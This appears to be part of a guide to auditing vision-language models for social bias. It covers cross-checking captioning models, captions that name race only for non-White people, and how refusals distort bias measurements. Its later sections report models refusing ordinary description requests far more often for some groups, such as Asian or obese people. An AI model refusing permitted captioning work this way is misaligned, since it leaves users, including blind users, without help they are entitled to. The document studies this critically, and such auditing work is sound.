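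Running a second captioning model on the same pictures is an easier check. If its captions mentioned torn clothes for about 10% of the pictures of each group, the auditor would have reason to suspect the first model. People could then look at the pictures for which only one model's caption mentions torn clothes. If both models' captions showed the same gap, the generator would be a more likely cause, but the two models might have learned the same false association from similar training data.

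*When Cars Have Stereotypes* made this kind of comparison and found correlations of 0.77 to 0.96 between the bias patterns that different vision-language models reported. A high correlation means the patterns were similar, but they could still be wrong. The choice of second model also matters. In *BiasIG* (2026), five existing models labelled the race of people in 1,000 generated pictures, with accuracies ranging from 71% to 89%. Further training raised one model's accuracy from 74% to nearly 99%.

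### Captions that name race for some people only

Checking the words in a caption does not reveal what the caption leaves out. In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) studied one such omission in captions from BLIP, an early captioning model. They used standardised portraits of people who had stated their own race and all wore the same grey T-shirt, so clothing and background cannot explain the results.

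BLIP's captions never mentioned the race of White people. They mentioned it for 13% to 37% of Asian people and 2% to 18% of Black people, depending on a setting that controls how varied the wording is. The captions named a race for Latino people only when wrongly describing them as Asian or Black.

*Marked Personas* is named for this markedness. Checking a caption against its picture would miss it, because a caption such as "a photo of an Asian woman" may be accurate. BLIP also called Asian people "Asian" but never "Asian American", while it usually called Black people "African American".

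*Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) reports the same pattern in CLIP. Given "a photo of a person" and labels that named a race, the model chose the plain label for 47.9% of White people, but for no more than 5.0% of people who were Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian or Latino. In a similar test with age labels, it chose the plain label for 59.0% of people in their thirties and 6.7% of those over 70. Auditors should therefore also count words such as "elderly".

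Human captions may be one source of this pattern. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* found that COCO's annotators mentioned race for 0.54% of people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared white, a ratio of 18 to one. More than a quarter of the captions that mentioned a white person's race also mentioned someone of another race. The annotators mentioned race far less often than BLIP did for both groups, perhaps partly because the plain portraits BLIP captioned leave little else to describe.

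Later studies found some evidence of the same pattern. Fraser and Kiritchenko list "African American" among the words most associated with InstructBLIP's descriptions of Black people. Huang and colleagues compared six models and found "Asian" among the most distinctive words in descriptions of Asian people from four of them, but not from GPT-4o or LLaVA. These lists do not show what share of captions named race, and all of these models date from 2024 or earlier. An auditor of a newer model would need to count the captions that name race for each group, including White people.

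### Refusals as missing data

Models sometimes refuse to describe a picture at all, and some refuse more often for certain groups. When Howard and colleagues asked for keywords, GPT-4o refused most often for pictures of obese people. In *VISTA* (2026), Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of requests about Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of requests about any group.

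Many auditors discard refusals before they score the text, a gap that *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examines. An invented example shows how this can affect a comparison:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refusals | 50 | 400 |
| Captions | 950 | 600 |
| Captions with a stereotype | 38 | 24 |
| Share of captions | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Share of pictures | 3.8% | 2.4% |
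| Share of pictures if every refusal hid a stereotype | 8.8% | 42.4% |

An auditor who looked only at the captions would find no disparity, although the model failed to describe 40% of the pictures of group B. Dividing the number of stereotyped captions by the number of all pictures would make group B seem better treated, because a picture without a caption can't add to the count of stereotypes. The last row is an extreme case, but it shows how little an auditor can conclude about group B from the remaining captions when so many are missing.

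The captions a model refuses to write are unlikely to be a random sample, since it may refuse the pictures most likely to lead to a stereotype, such as one of a person in a prison jumpsuit. In the disability audit, the abstention rate was 22.8% for genetic and developmental disorders and close to zero for vision and hearing impairments. Genetic and developmental disorders also had the lowest rate of unsupported interpretation of the nine categories, 23.4%, partly because there were fewer descriptions to judge.

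The wording of a request strongly affects how often models refuse to answer. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested five models on 300 prompts sampled from each of four bias benchmarks. Refusal rates ranged from 35% to 100%, depending on the model and benchmark. On the PAIRS benchmark, GPT-5 refused 52% of prompts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81%. Many such benchmarks ask for judgments that no picture can support, such as who is more intelligent, so refusing may be the right answer.

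Hirota and colleagues note that plain requests for a description avoid these refusals, but GPT-4o's 42% abstention rate shows that this depends on the rest of the prompt. They propose attaching a photograph as if it showed the user, then asking for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. No model refused, and the stories varied with the apparent gender and race of the person in the photograph. This method tests how a model treats its users but not how it would caption their pictures.

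Whether a higher refusal rate helps or harms a group depends on the request. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models harmful requests about different groups. The models refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims and less often when they were Christians or atheists, which left the latter groups less protected. When the request is for an ordinary caption, more refusals mean less help, and a blind user may get no description. An auditor therefore has to report refusals separately for each group and read the requests that caused them.
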